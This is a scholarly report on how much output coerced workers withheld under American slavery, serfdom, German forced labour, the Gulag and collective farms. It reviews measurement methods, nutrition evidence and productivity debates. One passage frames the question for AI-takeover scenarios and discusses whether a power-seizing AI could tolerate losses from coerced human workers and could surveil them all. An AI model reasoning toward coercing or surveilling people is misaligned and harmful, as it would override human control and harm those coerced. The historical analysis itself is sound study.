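# Output lost to withheld effort under coerced labor: estimates from slavery, serfdom, camps, collective farms and occupation

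## What is withheld effort, and which labor systems are compared?

Coerced labor is work that people do under threat of punishment and are not free to leave. Slaves, serfs, convicts, prisoners of war and deported civilians have all done it, and the people in charge of them have often complained that they did less than they could. Economic historians have tried to estimate the shortfall, but their estimates differ widely.

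According to Jopp's *War, Coal, and Forced Labor* (2021), the average prisoner of war in the coal mines of Germany's Ruhr district during the First World War produced 32 percent as much as the average regular miner. Enslaved cotton workers in the American South are at the other end of the range. Output per worker, calculated from the 1860 census figures compiled in Olmstead and Rhode's *Were Antebellum Cotton Plantations Factories in the Field?* (2015), was roughly 18 percent higher on plantations with fifty or more slaves than on free farms in the cotton-growing counties, but slightly lower on farms with fifteen slaves or fewer than on free farms.

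Both results can be true of coerced labor because output per worker depends on more than willingness. Prisoners in the Ruhr were often soldiers with no training as miners, living on short wartime rations, and they are compared with men who had cut coal for years. Field hands on big plantations had usually grown up with the crop. They worked good cotton land in large groups under an overseer, while nearby free families spent more of their time growing corn to eat, which was worth less at market prices. Planters had also paid for their workers and expected decades of labor from them, while the mines had prisoners only until the war ended.

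Neither ratio measures how much effort workers withheld. A prisoner who digs a third as much coal as a miner may be too hungry to dig more, and a field hand may produce more than a free farmer while still holding back a quarter of what she could do.

### What counts as withheld effort

Withheld effort is work that a person could do but deliberately does not, by slowness, carelessness, feigned illness or feigned incompetence. It excludes work lost to hunger, missing skills, broken tools or stupid orders. Both the ability to do more and the intent to do less are hard to check from outside.

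Most of the available figures measure relative productivity, which reflects more than withheld effort. It is the output of a coerced worker divided by that of a free worker on comparable work over the same time. For Jopp's Ruhr prisoner, it is 0.32. The productivity gap is one minus that number, here 0.68, and includes the effects of every cause. Withheld effort accounts for some part of the gap, possibly a small one. It can also exist without a gap, as with the field hand who produces more than the free farmer while holding back.

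The controller is whoever directs the coerced workers and takes what they produce. This can be an owner, a lord, a state, an occupying army or, hypothetically, an AI.

Free workers also withhold effort. Factory managers around 1900 called this "soldiering", which Olmstead and Rhode define as making a show of working to escape punishment. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management", built his system of timed tasks and incentive pay largely to stop it. A free worker who dislikes the pace can quit, and a dissatisfied employer can fire him. Under slavery, workers cannot leave and the threat of dismissal would hardly frighten them, so the controller has to use pain, hunger or some kind of reward.

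Withheld effort appeals to people in that position because it is easily mistaken for something else. An overseer who sees a badly hoed row cannot easily tell whether the worker was tired, ignorant or unwilling. Historians have had the same trouble. Ulrich Phillips, an early twentieth-century historian and apologist for slavery, held that Black workers were incompetent except under strict guidance and close supervision, a belief that Sutch (2018), in *The Economics of African American Slavery*, traces to prejudice rather than evidence. Anyone who starts from Phillips's assumption will read a deliberately spoiled job as proof of incapacity. A sympathetic reader may make the opposite mistake and take exhaustion for defiance.

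The political scientist James Scott, who lived among rice farmers in a Malaysian village in the late 1970s, called small, hidden, uncoordinated acts against a superior "everyday resistance". These acts include withheld effort, pilfering, gossip and feigned ignorance. Scott thought they could together have an effect on rulers, but his critics doubt it. The term also implies an intent to resist, which withheld effort does not require. A person may work slowly to spite the master, to save strength for her own garden, or because she is sick of hoeing, and the controller loses the same amount of work in each case.

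Several other ways of resisting are easy to confuse with withheld effort, and they do different things to output.

Sabotage destroys something that already exists, so the loss can exceed the value of the saboteur's own labor. A miner who wrecks a pump can do the mine far more damage than he would by digging slowly for a month. The loss from slow work is limited, because even when a person withholds all effort, the controller loses only what she would have produced and whatever he spent on feeding and guarding her.

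Theft reduces the controller's share of the harvest without reducing the harvest itself. When a farm worker carries grain home under her coat, studies that measure only what reached the controller's barn will wrongly count that grain as lost production.

When workers flee, total output falls, but output per remaining worker may stay the same, so an estimate that divides output by head count will not include the loss.

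Workers who openly refuse to work lose the protection of concealment. Strikes occasionally broke out in the Soviet camps, and hardened criminals there sometimes refused to work and made weaker prisoners do their share. Most prisoners could not risk refusing, because a refuser identified himself to the guards and lost his food.

Withheld effort can be hard to separate from sabotage and incapacity. Carelessness that ruins a hoe lies somewhere between slow work and sabotage. A prisoner who fakes a fever is withholding effort, but one who injures his own hand to get out of logging has destroyed his capacity to work, and his low output afterward is due to disability. False accounting also makes withheld effort harder to measure. Gulag prisoners and their foremen padded work reports so routinely that camp slang had a word for it, *tufta*. Padding lets people withhold effort without the records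 showing it, so official figures from such places can understate the output lost.

### The labor systems

**American slavery.** By 1860 white owners in the Southern states held nearly four million Black people as property. Enslavement was for life and passed from mother to child. The main work was growing cotton, but enslaved people also grew sugar, tobacco and rice and did domestic work. Owners and overseers punished them with the whip and threatened to sell them away from their families. Owners also had a financial stake in each worker's survival. Sutch puts the value of slaves in 1860 at nearly 60 percent of all capital invested in agriculture. Historians usually define a plantation as a farm whose owner had twenty or more slaves. Economists often use finer size classes, because much of the dispute over productivity is about whether large farms differed from small ones.

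**European serfdom.** From the Middle Ages until the nineteenth century (1861 in Russia), lords in much of Europe could demand labor from peasants who had no right to leave the estate. A serf who owed labor dues worked the lord's fields for part of the week, commonly three days in Russia, and fed his family from a plot he farmed on the other days. In medieval England, the lord's court fined serfs for bad or missed work. A Russian landowner could have a serf flogged, hand him over to the army or send him to Siberia. Many serfs owed rent in money or produce instead of labor, so they had no work on the lord's land to shirk.

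**War prisoners and deportees.** In both world wars Germany put captured soldiers to work in agriculture, mines and factories, and in the Second it also deported civilians on a huge scale. About 12 million people worked for Nazi Germany as foreign civilian laborers, prisoners of war or concentration camp inmates. Their conditions ranged from near-ordinary employment, for some Western Europeans in the early years, to work that killed people. Factories could punish withheld effort by having foreign workers sent to a "work education camp" for slowness or absence. The maximum term of 56 days suited the firms because they got the worker back, starved and visibly beaten, as a warning to the rest.

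**The Gulag.** The Soviet state ran its main camp system from 1930 to 1959, and up to 20 million people passed through it. They felled timber, mined, and dug canals and railway beds in places where free workers were hard to recruit. Camp officials tied food to the output norm, the quantity of work a person had to complete in a set time. A prisoner who met the norm might get 800 grams of bread a day, and one who fell short might get 500 or even 200. The norms were often too high, and even a full ration left people underfed, so cutting a prisoner's food for low output reduced the next day's output further. Camp commanders could also use punishment cells, harsher postings and longer sentences.

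**Collective farms.** From the end of the 1920s, the Soviet government forced peasants to pool their land and animals in state-controlled farms. China and North Vietnam did much the same in the 1950s, and Vietnam extended the system to the south after 1975. Members earned credits for days worked or tasks completed, and at the end of the year they divided what remained after the state had taken its share. A member who did too little lost credits, and in the Soviet Union could also lose the household's private plot or, from 1942, be prosecuted.

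**Work under occupation.** Between 1939 and 1945, most people in German-occupied Europe kept working in their own towns, in mines, railways, shipyards and farms that now served the German war economy. Occupiers and collaborating governments enforced the work with ration cards, labor conscription, arrest and the threat of deportation to Germany. Much of this work only partly fits the definition of coerced labor, since a Danish farmer or a French clerk drew an income and could often change jobs. Polish and Ukrainian villagers, however, had far less freedom.

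The collective farm fits the definition least well of these six, but there are two reasons to call its members coerced. First, they could not leave freely. The Soviet Union denied most of its collective farmers internal passports until the 1970s, and household registration kept Chinese and Vietnamese farmers in their villages. Second, they had to deliver grain to the state at prices the state fixed, sometimes even when this left them hungry. Soviet peasants joked that the Communist Party's Russian initials, VKP, stood for "second serfdom".

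Scholars who object to comparing collective farmers with slaves also have good reasons. Nobody owned the farmers or could sell their children. They lived with their families, most kept a private plot, and millions of Soviet villagers got away through the army, schools or recruitment for industry. Some joined willingly, at least in the early years.

A more serious difficulty is that the pay system on collective farms also discouraged effort. If a hundred households share a harvest more or less equally, a member who works harder keeps about a hundredth of the extra grain. She has a reason to slack even in a cooperative that she joined freely and can leave at any time. Part of the output that collective farms lost was therefore due to badly designed pay and would have been lost without coercion. The farms stay in the comparison because observers reported hidden slacking there by people who could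 not leave.

Historians are similarly reluctant to use the word "slavery" for the Gulag. A camp sentence had an end date, at least on paper, and no camp commander had paid for his prisoners. The second difference also matters for output, because an official who can replace dead prisoners from the next transport has little reason to keep the living fit to work.

### Two questions about the loss

The basic questions about all these systems are how much output is lost and how much of that loss is deliberate. Whether the loss matters to the controller is a separate question, because he lives on what is left of the output after he has paid for the workers' subsistence or wages and for guarding and supervising them. This remainder is called the controller's surplus.

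In an invented example, a free worker produces goods worth 100 and earns 80, leaving the employer 20. A coerced worker on the same job produces only 60 and costs 25 to feed and house and 10 to guard, leaving the controller 25. The controller has lost 40 percent of the output but still keeps more than the employer of free labor. If the coerced worker slows down further, the controller's surplus shrinks quickly, and at an output of 35 he has nothing left. Withheld effort therefore hurts him more when output is already close to 35.

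In this example, the controller gains but society as a whole is worse off, as measured by aggregate surplus. This is the value of output minus all the costs of producing it, including the coerced workers' exhaustion, injury and misery, which the controller does not count.

For the same reason, profits are poor evidence of full effort. Sutch's best guess is that owning slaves in the South returned an average of 6 to 8 percent a year, about the same as other investments of the time. Buyers based the price of a slave on what they expected that person to earn for them. If enslaved workers had held back more effort, buyers would have offered less, and the return on a new purchase would have settled near the same level. People who already owned slaves when prices fell would have borne the loss.

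Writers on AI takeover, the scenario in which an AI system seizes power from people against their will, are interested in whether the lost output matters to the controller. Such an AI might for some years need people to run mines, power stations and chip factories, until machines could replace them. If workers can make themselves useless to whoever coerces them, this dependence limits what the AI could do and perhaps weakens its reason to try. It offers little protection if a controller can easily tolerate a loss of 40 or even 60 percent. The historical estimates also come from controllers who could watch only a few of their workers at a time, whereas an AI might be able to watch all of them.

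## How is lost output measured, and how much of it is deliberate?

Historians who call coerced workers unproductive may mean that any of three measures is low. Output per worker is total output, such as a harvest or the coal mined, divided by the number of workers. Output per hour is the same output divided by the hours they worked. Total factor productivity is output relative to the combined inputs of labor, land, and capital (such as tools and animals), usually weighted by their shares of total cost.

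Coerced workers can do well on output per worker but badly on output per hour and total factor productivity, because a controller can lengthen the working day and put them on better land. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coerced field worker produces 110 bushels a year in 3,000 hours, and a free one produces 100 bushels in 2,400 hours. The coerced worker's relative productivity is 1.10 per worker but only 0.88 per hour. If she also has 50 percent more land and equipment, and labor makes up 60 percent of costs, her combined inputs are about 34 percent larger than the free worker's (1.25^0.6 × 1.5^0.4), and her total factor productivity is 0.82 of his.

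Slow work lowers output per hour because the time still counts as hours worked. Feigned illness may lower only output per worker, since a week in bed with a pretended fever leaves output per hour unchanged if the record counts only hours worked.

The labor total should also include the people who guard and drive the workers. According to the International Labour Office's *The Exploitation of Foreign Labour by Germany* (1945), the German war economy needed more labor per unit of output than other industrial countries did, partly because so many able-bodied Germans were overseeing foreigners. The report also lists other causes, namely substitute raw materials, which took more labor to make than the originals, and the huge staffs of the police and the Nazi Party. It is therefore a mistake to divide German output by the whole workforce and attribute the poor result to unwilling foreigners.

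### Six ways to estimate the gap

The most direct method is to compare coerced and free workers at the same workplace, such as a manor where serfs and hired men mowed the same meadows. Both groups had the same weather and bosses, and often the same tools, so the comparison removes most differences in equipment and organization. It does not remove differences in skill and health, since prisoners often arrive without training and a camp may keep its strongest men for itself and send out the rest. Managers also tend to assign people who cannot complain to the worst places. Losing the weakest prisoners to death or the infirmary biases the figure in the other direction, because it raises average output among those still at work although nobody is working harder.

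Where owners rented out their workers, the rent gives some idea of what those workers produced, because a hirer will not knowingly pay more for a worker than the work is worth to him. If, for example, a free laborer costs him 100 a month and a coerced one 70, he presumably expects about 70 percent of the output from the coerced one. The 70 has to include everything he pays, such as 40 to the owner, 20 for food and housing and 10 for guarding. A historian who compared only the rent with the free wage would get 40 percent, which is too low. The method also requires hirers to compete with one another. The SS fixed the daily fees at which German firms hired camp inmates, so those fees are weak evidence of output.

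Economists with data on many farms can estimate a production function, a formula that predicts output from inputs. A common version is Q = A × L^a × K^b × T^c, where Q is output, L is labor, K is capital and T is land, and the exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. A is total factor productivity, which economists compare between farms with and without coerced workers. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman's index of the efficiency of Southern plantations uses a related method. The method's weakness is that A includes the effects of everything the data leave out. Better soil, a more valuable crop and a good harvest year all raise A, and withheld effort lowers it, so a farm with excellent land and reluctant workers can look average.

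The method also needs prices to add different products together, and in a planned economy officials set the prices. Ryabova (2024), in *Economic aspects of the effectiveness of forced labor*, examined the surviving accounts of a Siberian logging camp, South Kuzbass, for 1950 to 1956. In 1952 its prisoners produced goods worth 117 million rubles. The camp spent 160 million in total, including guards and administration, of which 108 million went to the prisoners' upkeep. The prisoners' output therefore covered their upkeep, but the camp ran a deficit of 43 million. Had the planners priced the same goods 37 percent higher, output would have covered all the camp's costs.

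Ryabova explains that historians of the Gulag disagree about what "effective" labor means. Some compare output with cost, and others compare prisoners with free workers. A third group considers whether the camps finished politically urgent jobs quickly, whatever the cost. A camp could meet this third standard even if each prisoner produced very little.

Researchers can compare a region's output before and after emancipation or the breakup of collective farms, but other things usually changed at the same time. In the American South, the war that brought emancipation also wrecked railways and killed draft animals. Freed families chose to work fewer hours, and many women left the fields. Output per head would have fallen for these reasons even if people had worked more willingly in each hour, so the comparison understates the output lost to withheld effort under slavery. Studies of decollectivization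 can overstate the loss, because governments sometimes raised crop prices in the same years that they gave land back to households.

Treatment-effects models are meant to account for simultaneous changes by adding a comparison group that went through the same events without coerced workers. Jopp (2018), in *On the economics of forced labour*, complained that much of the evidence on forced workers' productivity is anecdotal. He used data on every mine in the Ruhr coalfield, where many mines, but not all, took on prisoners of war from 1915. One of his estimators, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in productivity at mines without prisoners from the change at mines with them. The other, a "doubly robust" estimator, combines a model of which mines got prisoners with a model of productivity, and gives a sound answer if either model is right. His later figure of 32 percent for the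 average prisoner also comes from this approach.

The subtraction assumes that regular miners produce as much at mines with prisoners as at mines without them. In an invented example, output per man falls from 100 to 85 at a mine without prisoners and from 100 to 70 at a mine where prisoners make up a quarter of the workforce. If the regular miners at the second mine still produce 85 each, the prisoners must produce 25 each to bring the average down to 70, and their relative productivity is 0.29. But regular miners have to teach and watch the newcomers. If that reduces their own output by 5 percent, the prisoners must be producing about 38 each, and their relative productivity is 0.44. The mine loses the same amount of coal either way, but less of the loss reflects the prisoners' own work if the regular miners also produce less. The mines that asked for prisoners may also have been those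 that lost their best men to the army, and the statistical adjustment can correct for that only if the losses were recorded.

Finally, managers themselves reported output, usually as a percentage of an output norm or of what a regular worker does. These reports are plentiful but are the least reliable evidence. Prisoners and foremen in the Gulag padded the figures, and Ryabova adds that from 1954, ministry orders led the camps to regularly destroy old documents, including production records.

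Even honest reports of this kind depend on the target. The South Kuzbass camp produced 18 percent less in 1955 than in 1952, but it fulfilled 98 percent of its production plan, up from 97 percent, because planners had cut the target. Norms can also change how people work, since workers who expect a good month to raise the next month's norm have a reason to hide how much they can produce. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A crew that reports exactly 100 percent every month may be working at its limit, or it may be holding back to keep its norm from rising.

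Managers had reasons to distort their reports in both directions. A camp commander whose bonus depended on the plan would overstate output. The manager of a factory that had missed its target could blame lazy foreigners, which was safer than blaming his own planning or the ministry that had failed to send steel. German firms that faced compensation claims after 1945 had a motive to call forced labor nearly worthless. Survivors might prefer to remember low output as defiance, which is more honorable than exhaustion. Neither side's accounts are enough to establish how much of the shortfall was deliberate.

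### Splitting the gap into causes

All six methods estimate the productivity gap, and none of them shows which part of it is withheld effort. One way to set out the problem is to write relative productivity as a product of four factors:

relative productivity = health × skill and job match × equipment and organization × effort

Each factor compares the coerced worker with the free one, so 1 means no difference. The factors multiply because each applies to the output that remains after the others. If a starving man has a blunt saw, for example, the saw takes a share of an output that hunger has already reduced.

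Suppose a prisoner produces half as much as a free worker. Suppose also that hunger and illness leave him with 0.75 of a healthy man's capacity, that lack of training multiplies his output by 0.85, and that poor tools multiply it by 0.95. The product of these factors is 0.606, so he would produce about 61 percent of the free worker's output if he tried equally hard. He actually produces 50 percent, so his effort factor is 0.50 / 0.606, or about 0.83. He is withholding about 17 percent of what he could produce in his condition.

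Withheld effort accounts for about 11 of the 50 points lost, measured against the free worker's output. That figure depends on which problem is solved first. If the controller first gave the prisoner food, training and good tools, the same reluctance would reduce output by 17 points, because the prisoner would be able to produce more. Logarithms avoid this difficulty, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. On that scale, effort accounts for 28 percent of the gap (ln 0.83 divided by ln 0.50), health for 42 percent, skill for 23 and equipment for 7. A manager who reported that this man did half a day's work out of laziness would state his output correctly but wrongly blame laziness for most of the loss.

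The answer is very sensitive to the health factor. In the table, observed output stays at 0.50, skill at 0.85 and equipment at 0.95.

| Assumed health factor | Implied effort factor | Effort withheld | Share of the gap, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.62 | 38% | 69% |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 31% | 54% |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 17% | 28% |
| 0.65 | 0.95 | 5% | 7% |
| 0.62 | 1.00 | none | none |

Estimates of how much effort the prisoners withheld depend on what a historian assumes about their health. The same output implies that they withheld almost a third of their effort if they were nearly healthy, but none if they had lost 38 percent of their capacity.

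Hunger alone can plausibly produce a factor near the bottom of the table. Bliss and Stern (1978), in *Productivity, Wages and Nutrition*, reviewed nutritional research on food and work, including a survey of German industry in the Second World War. Between 1939 and 1944, the food energy available to steelworkers above a basic 2,200 Calories a day fell from 1,900 to 1,150, a drop of 39 percent. Steel output per man fell by 36 percent, which would correspond to a health factor of 0.64. Hunger probably caused only part of that fall, because German steelworks also faced bombing, interrupted supplies and untrained replacements.

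The estimate of effort is whatever remains after the other three estimates, so it includes all their errors. If each of the three in the example could be 10 percent too high or too low, the effort factor could lie anywhere between 0.62 and 1.13. A value above 1 would mean that the prisoner tried harder than the free worker, which is possible when an overseer threatens to whip him.

Under the formula, a field hand can also produce more than a free farmer while holding back. If excellent land gives her an equipment and organization factor of 1.3 and her effort factor is 0.8, she produces 4 percent more than he does, other things equal.

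The factors are not independent. A worker who pretends not to understand a machine is withholding effort, but the loss will appear under skill. A worker who doesn't sharpen his axe lowers the equipment factor. Where rations depended on output, some of the loss attributed to poor health may have begun as withheld effort.

The measured shortfall also depends on whom the coerced workers are compared with. Free people also work less hard when their pay does not depend on what they produce. *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, Shearer's study of tree planters paid piece rates and fixed wages, cites an earlier estimate by Paarsch and Shearer that piece rates raised output by 21 percent. By that estimate, planters on fixed wages produced 1/1.21, or 0.83, of what planters on piece rates did, which happens to equal the prisoner's effort factor in the example. If the free workers earn piece rates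 and the coerced workers get the same soup however much they produce, the lack of reward alone could explain a shortfall of that size, without any effect from coercion or resistance.

### Cannot or will not

Health and effort are linked in a hungry person, although the formula treats them as separate. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment on 32 conscientious objectors, aged 20 to 33, at the University of Minnesota during the Second World War. According to *Modeling transitions in body composition*, a later analysis of the data, the men were in good condition and ate about 3,500 Calories a day at the end of the control period, while walking 22 miles a week outdoors and doing custodial work. The researchers then restricted their food for 24 weeks, to about 1,600 Calories a day according to Bliss and Stern.

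Bliss and Stern reproduce a table that distinguishes a man's capacity for prolonged physical work from the work he actually did. At a weight loss of 10 percent, capacity was down by 10 percent and actual work by 20 percent. At 15 percent, capacity was down by 30 percent and actual work by 50 percent. At 20 percent, capacity was down by 50 percent and actual work by 80 percent. These numbers need some caution because Bliss and Stern took them from a 1962 publication of the Freedom From Hunger Campaign, and at least the last rows must be extrapolations. The table continues to a weight loss of 50 percent, about twice what the volunteers lost.

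These men had no master to resist, since they had volunteered and believed in the purpose of the experiment. Yet at 15 percent weight loss, they did only 71 percent (0.50/0.70) of the work they were still capable of. If they had been prisoners, a historian who used capacity as the health factor would have concluded that they were withholding 29 percent of their effort. Using the work that starving volunteers actually do as the health factor would have reduced that estimate to zero.

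The arithmetic of food shows why people slow down. Bliss and Stern write the energy a person gets from food as the sum of three uses:

c = f(n, W)/e + α ΔW + k W^β

Here c is energy from food over some period, and W is body weight. The first term is the food energy used for work. In it, f is the mechanical work needed for n tasks, and e, the body's efficiency, is about 0.25, so each Calorie of work takes about four Calories of food. The second term is energy stored as new weight, or drawn from the body when the term is negative, at about 5 Calories per gram. The third is the energy needed for maintenance, which includes digestion, washing and dressing. For a standard man of 65 kilograms, the official recommendation at the time was 2,600 Calories a day for maintenance and another 400 for moderate work.

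Suppose a prisoner gets only the 2,600. He can still do the work today, but the missing 400 Calories will come out of his body at about 80 grams a day, and in less than three months he will have lost a tenth of his weight. Whether he "could" do the work therefore depends on the period considered. He could not keep it up for a year, and a man who sees this coming will work slowly now. In studies of European prisoners of war in the Far East, which Bliss and Stern quote from a nutrition textbook, men on about 1,600 Calories a day lost 20 to 25 percent of their weight over many weeks and then stopped losing it. Many survived at that level until their liberation three years later. In Minnesota, weight stabilized in a similar way, mainly because voluntary movement fell markedly.

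Saving strength is withheld effort, as defined here, if the person does it deliberately and could have done more. Both conditions are doubtful for a starving prisoner, who may not even know that he is saving strength. Bliss and Stern quote Indian nutritionists who observed that people can adapt to an insufficient ration at a low level of vitality without realizing that they are underfed. If the same is true of the prisoner, even his honest answer would not settle whether he is withholding effort.

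The strength a worker saves by holding back was available to his controller only if the controller did not need him for long. A slave owner who wants him alive next year could not have used it, but a camp commander with replacements on the way can beat him until it is used up.

How much people slow down when underfed also depends on their fat reserves. *Daily physical activity as determined by age, body mass and energy balance*, a review of feeding experiments, reports that underfeeding had little or no effect on physical activity in studies whose subjects were mostly overweight or obese. A newly captured soldier with some fat on him may therefore keep up his pace for weeks on a ration that would slow a long-term prisoner at once. Estimates that apply a single health factor to all prisoners miss this difference.

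### Has anyone measured effort directly?

No published study appears to isolate the effort factor for slaves, serfs, prisoners or any other coerced workers. The closest attempt concerns free farming households. In *A Test for Moral Hazard in the Labor Market*, Foster and Rosenzweig (1994) inferred effort from records of people's health, food consumption and working time. A person who loses weight while eating the same amount and working the same hours has probably exerted herself more. They found that people put in less effort under time wages and sharecropping than under piece rates or on their own farms.

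Applying this method to a labor camp would require prisoners' weights and the food they actually ate, after theft by cooks and guards. The errors would be large, because the energy spent on work is a small difference between two large numbers. Bliss and Stern found that one published maintenance figure implied 2,210 Calories a day for the standard man, while the official one gave 2,600. That gap is almost as large as the entire allowance for moderate work. Following the same people over time, as Foster and Rosenzweig did, reduces this problem. But the method measures only exertion, so a prisoner who worked hard at the wrong task or spent his energy mending his own shoes would count as a diligent worker.

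Experiments with free workers can better separate the causes of low output. In *Asymmetric Information in Labor Contracts*, Herbst (2024) gave data-entry workers a choice between a randomly varied hourly wage and a standard piece rate, to distinguish whether output is low under hourly pay because people slack or because slower people prefer it. The equivalent for coerced labor would be to assign similar people at random to freedom or captivity and keep their food, training and tools the same. This would be unethical, and the people who controlled coerced workers in the past, who might have been able to do it, had no interest in feeding both groups the same.

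Feeding people more and measuring their output would also test the health factor. In Guatemala, researchers gave cane cutters in one community a sweetened drink worth 650 Calories a day and those in another a drink with almost no energy. The first group ate about 300 Calories less at home, so their net gain was about half of what they drank. They still tended to work harder and produce more than the others, according to preliminary results reported by Bliss and Stern. These were free workers who were presumably willing to earn more once they had the strength. If prisoners' output did not rise after better meals, that would suggest unwillingness, though people who have starved for months need time to recover.

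Historians can instead look for a sudden change in rewards or threats. If a camp introduces a bonus and output rises by 20 percent the next day, the increase must come mainly from effort, because workers have had no time to grow stronger or learn the trade. The increase is a minimum estimate of the daily output they had been holding back. It is less clear whether they could have kept up that pace for months, especially if the bonus was bread, since the extra food may itself have helped sustain them.

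## Did enslaved workers in the American South produce less than free workers?

Enslaved workers probably did not produce less than free workers, measured by output per worker over a year. Estimates from the 1860 census suggest that they produced more, at least on plantations with more than about fifteen slaves. Adam Smith had expected the opposite, because people who cannot keep what they make have little reason to exert themselves. Economists still disagree about how much of the plantations' advantage came from the workers and how much from cotton, good land and long hours.

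### The comparison for 1860

Fogel and Engerman (1974), in *Time on the Cross*, compared the total factor productivity of southern and northern farming with this index:

G = (Q/L)^0.58 × (Q/K)^0.17 × (Q/T)^0.25

Q is the value of farm output at uniform national prices, and L, K and T are again labor, capital and land. The exponents are the input weights, which Fogel and Engerman took from their estimate of a production function for southern farms and applied to both regions.

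By their corrected figures, the South produced 102.5 percent of the North's output with 93.3 percent of its labor, 53.4 percent of its capital and 50.5 percent of its land. The weighted total of southern inputs was 72.8 percent of the northern total, so the South produced 1.41 times as much per unit of input (102.5 divided by 72.8). They then lowered this ratio to 1.35 using data from a sample of individual southern farms. The lower ratio is the source of the well-known claim that southern agriculture was 35 percent more efficient than northern agriculture.

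Very little of this advantage was in output per worker, which was 10 percent higher in the South before the last correction (102.5/93.3) and about 2 percent higher after it. The rest comes from the South's small amounts of capital and land, and the figure for land is open to doubt. Southern farms had 26 percent more acres than northern ones, but Fogel and Engerman used land prices to adjust for quality, which reduced the South's land to about half of the North's. Without that adjustment, the ratio of 1.41 would have been 1.12. An acre near a canal or a growing city costs more than a remote acre with the same soil, so low prices do not prove that the land was poor. Fogel and Engerman also made an error in the opposite direction by leaving free women's farm work out of the northern labor total. By their own estimate, this could understate the South's advantage by up to 19 percent.

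The regional averages combine slave plantations with the farms of free white families. The table separates these farms and plantations by size, with northern farming set at 100 and figures rounded. The "Old South" means the older, slave-exporting states, and the "New South" means the newer cotton states to the west.

| Slaves on the farm | Old South | New South | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 113 | 109 |
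| 1 to 15 | 103 | 127 | 118 |
| 16 to 50 | 125 | 176 | 158 |
| 51 or more | 135 | 155 | 146 |

Farms with slaves were on average 28.5 percent more efficient than southern farms without them, but farms with fifteen or fewer slaves were only slightly more efficient. Owning slaves was therefore not enough to produce the full advantage.

Fogel and Engerman's explanation was the gang system. On larger plantations, overseers sorted field hands by ability, gave each group one operation such as plowing or hoeing, and made the groups depend on one another so that everyone had to keep up. Small farms had too few hands for this. Parman (2012), in *American Economic History*, cites later estimates that gang plantations were 39 percent more efficient than free farms and that a gang worker produced in 35 minutes what other farmers produced in an hour.

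The 35-minute figure seems to be calculated from the 39 percent figure. If labor has a weight of 0.58, workers must be 1.76 times as productive to raise total factor productivity by 39 percent (1.76^0.58 = 1.39), and at that rate they would do an hour's work in 34 minutes (60 / 1.76). If it was calculated this way, the 35-minute figure depends on the assumption that the whole advantage came from labor, and it is not separate evidence of how fast gangs worked.

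Toman (2005), in *The gang system and comparative advantage*, compared gangs with the task system, under which slaves got a fixed job for the day and could stop when they finished it. In Parman's table of the results, an additional man added 1.25 times as much output in a gang as under the task system, and an additional woman almost 1.9 times as much. Either better organization or harder driving could explain the difference. The task system also exposed slaves to the ratchet effect, since an owner who saw them finish early could set a bigger task.

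### Hours, crops and weather

The economists Paul David and Peter Temin objected that the index ignores how long people worked. Fogel and Engerman had conceded the point in their volume on methods. They measured labor in years, so if big planters made people work more hours a day or more days a year, the extra output would look like greater efficiency.

But longer hours could hardly explain the whole gap. To make slave farms 28.5 percent more efficient, enslaved workers would have had to work 54 percent more hours than free farmers (1.54^0.58 = 1.285). If a free farmer worked 2,400 hours a year, an enslaved worker would have had to work about 3,700, or ten hours a day, every day of the year. In *Without Consent or Contract* (1989), Fogel argued that gang workers worked fewer hours than northern farmers but much harder in each hour. If he was right, the effort factor on these plantations,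 as defined in this report's formula, was well above 1.

Gavin Wright, another economic historian, argued that because the index values output in dollars, strong world demand for cotton in 1860 would make large plantations look efficient even if nobody on them worked faster or better than a free farmer. Large plantations planted more cotton than other southern farms, and hardly any northern farms grew it. The historian Thomas Haskell made a related argument in The New York Review of Books, that a ratio of output to input could not support the conclusions about efficiency that Fogel and Engerman drew from it.

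This is a good reason not to treat the index as a measure of effort. It matters less to a controller, who sells the crop and does not care whether his income comes from the workers' speed or from his power to decide what they plant.

The 1860 census recorded the 1859 harvest, which was unusually good in parts of the cotton belt. *The Effect of the 1859 Crop Year Upon Relative Productivity* attributes more than 20 percent of the growth in cotton output between 1849 and 1859 to the difference between the two seasons, and finds that adjusting for the season removes much of the slave farms' advantage. But the good weather was in the New South. The Old South had a relatively poor cotton year, yet large plantations there were still 37 percent more efficient than free farms there. Weather can't easily explain that gap, although crop choice might.

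Other economists tried more flexible formulas. With fixed exponents, a 10 percent increase in labor raises output by the same percentage on every farm. Elizabeth Field (1988) used a translog production function, which adds squares and products of the logarithms of the inputs so that the effect of an added input can vary with the size and makeup of the farm. *The Relative Efficiency Of Slave Agriculture* (Hofler and Folland 1991) reports that she found an upward shift in output at about fifteen slaves, the size at which Fogel and Engerman thought gangs became practical. Grabowski and Pasurka, using another method, found no relationship between the size of slave farms and their efficiency.

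Field's result is the better evidence that gangs had an effect, because the jump appears where the theory predicts. It doesn't show whether gangs made people's work more useful or only made them work harder. None of these studies supports the old belief that slaves were poor workers who produced much less than free farmers.

### What happened when the force ended

Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch's *One Kind of Freedom* (1977) is the main source on labor after emancipation. It estimates that hours worked fell by 40 to 55 percent for Black women and 15 to 20 percent for Black men, according to Hornbeck and Logan's *One Giant Leap* (2025). Women shifted much of that time to housework and child care, which planters had centralized or discouraged. *One Giant Leap* also reports that the slave states' agricultural output fell by 33 percent between 1860 and 1880. This presumably means output per head,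 since the South's cotton crop was slightly larger in 1879 than in 1859. Ransom and Sutch attributed the decline to the smaller supply of Black labor, not to wartime destruction.

These figures measure the output that force added, not the output that enslaved workers withheld. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman could produce 100 units a year if she worked as hard as her health allowed. Her owner forces her to produce 80. Once free, she chooses to produce 60 and spends the remaining time on her children. Her output falls by 20 units, which is the amount that force had added. The output she withheld as a slave is a different 20 units, the gap between 80 and 100. If her limit had been 85 or 130, her output would still have fallen from 80 to 60, so the size of the fall can't be used to estimate how much she had withheld.

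If women had supplied two-fifths of the labor, total hours fell by about 30 percent after emancipation, which at a labor weight of 0.58 would reduce output by 19 percent. Output should have fallen by less than this if slaves had dawdled through many of their hours and stopped once they worked for themselves, but it fell by more. However, the South had also lost draft animals, credit and the gang system, and any of these losses could have hidden a greater willingness to work. Most freed families also farmed as sharecroppers, so they owed the landlord a large part of any additional crop.

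### The whip or the seed

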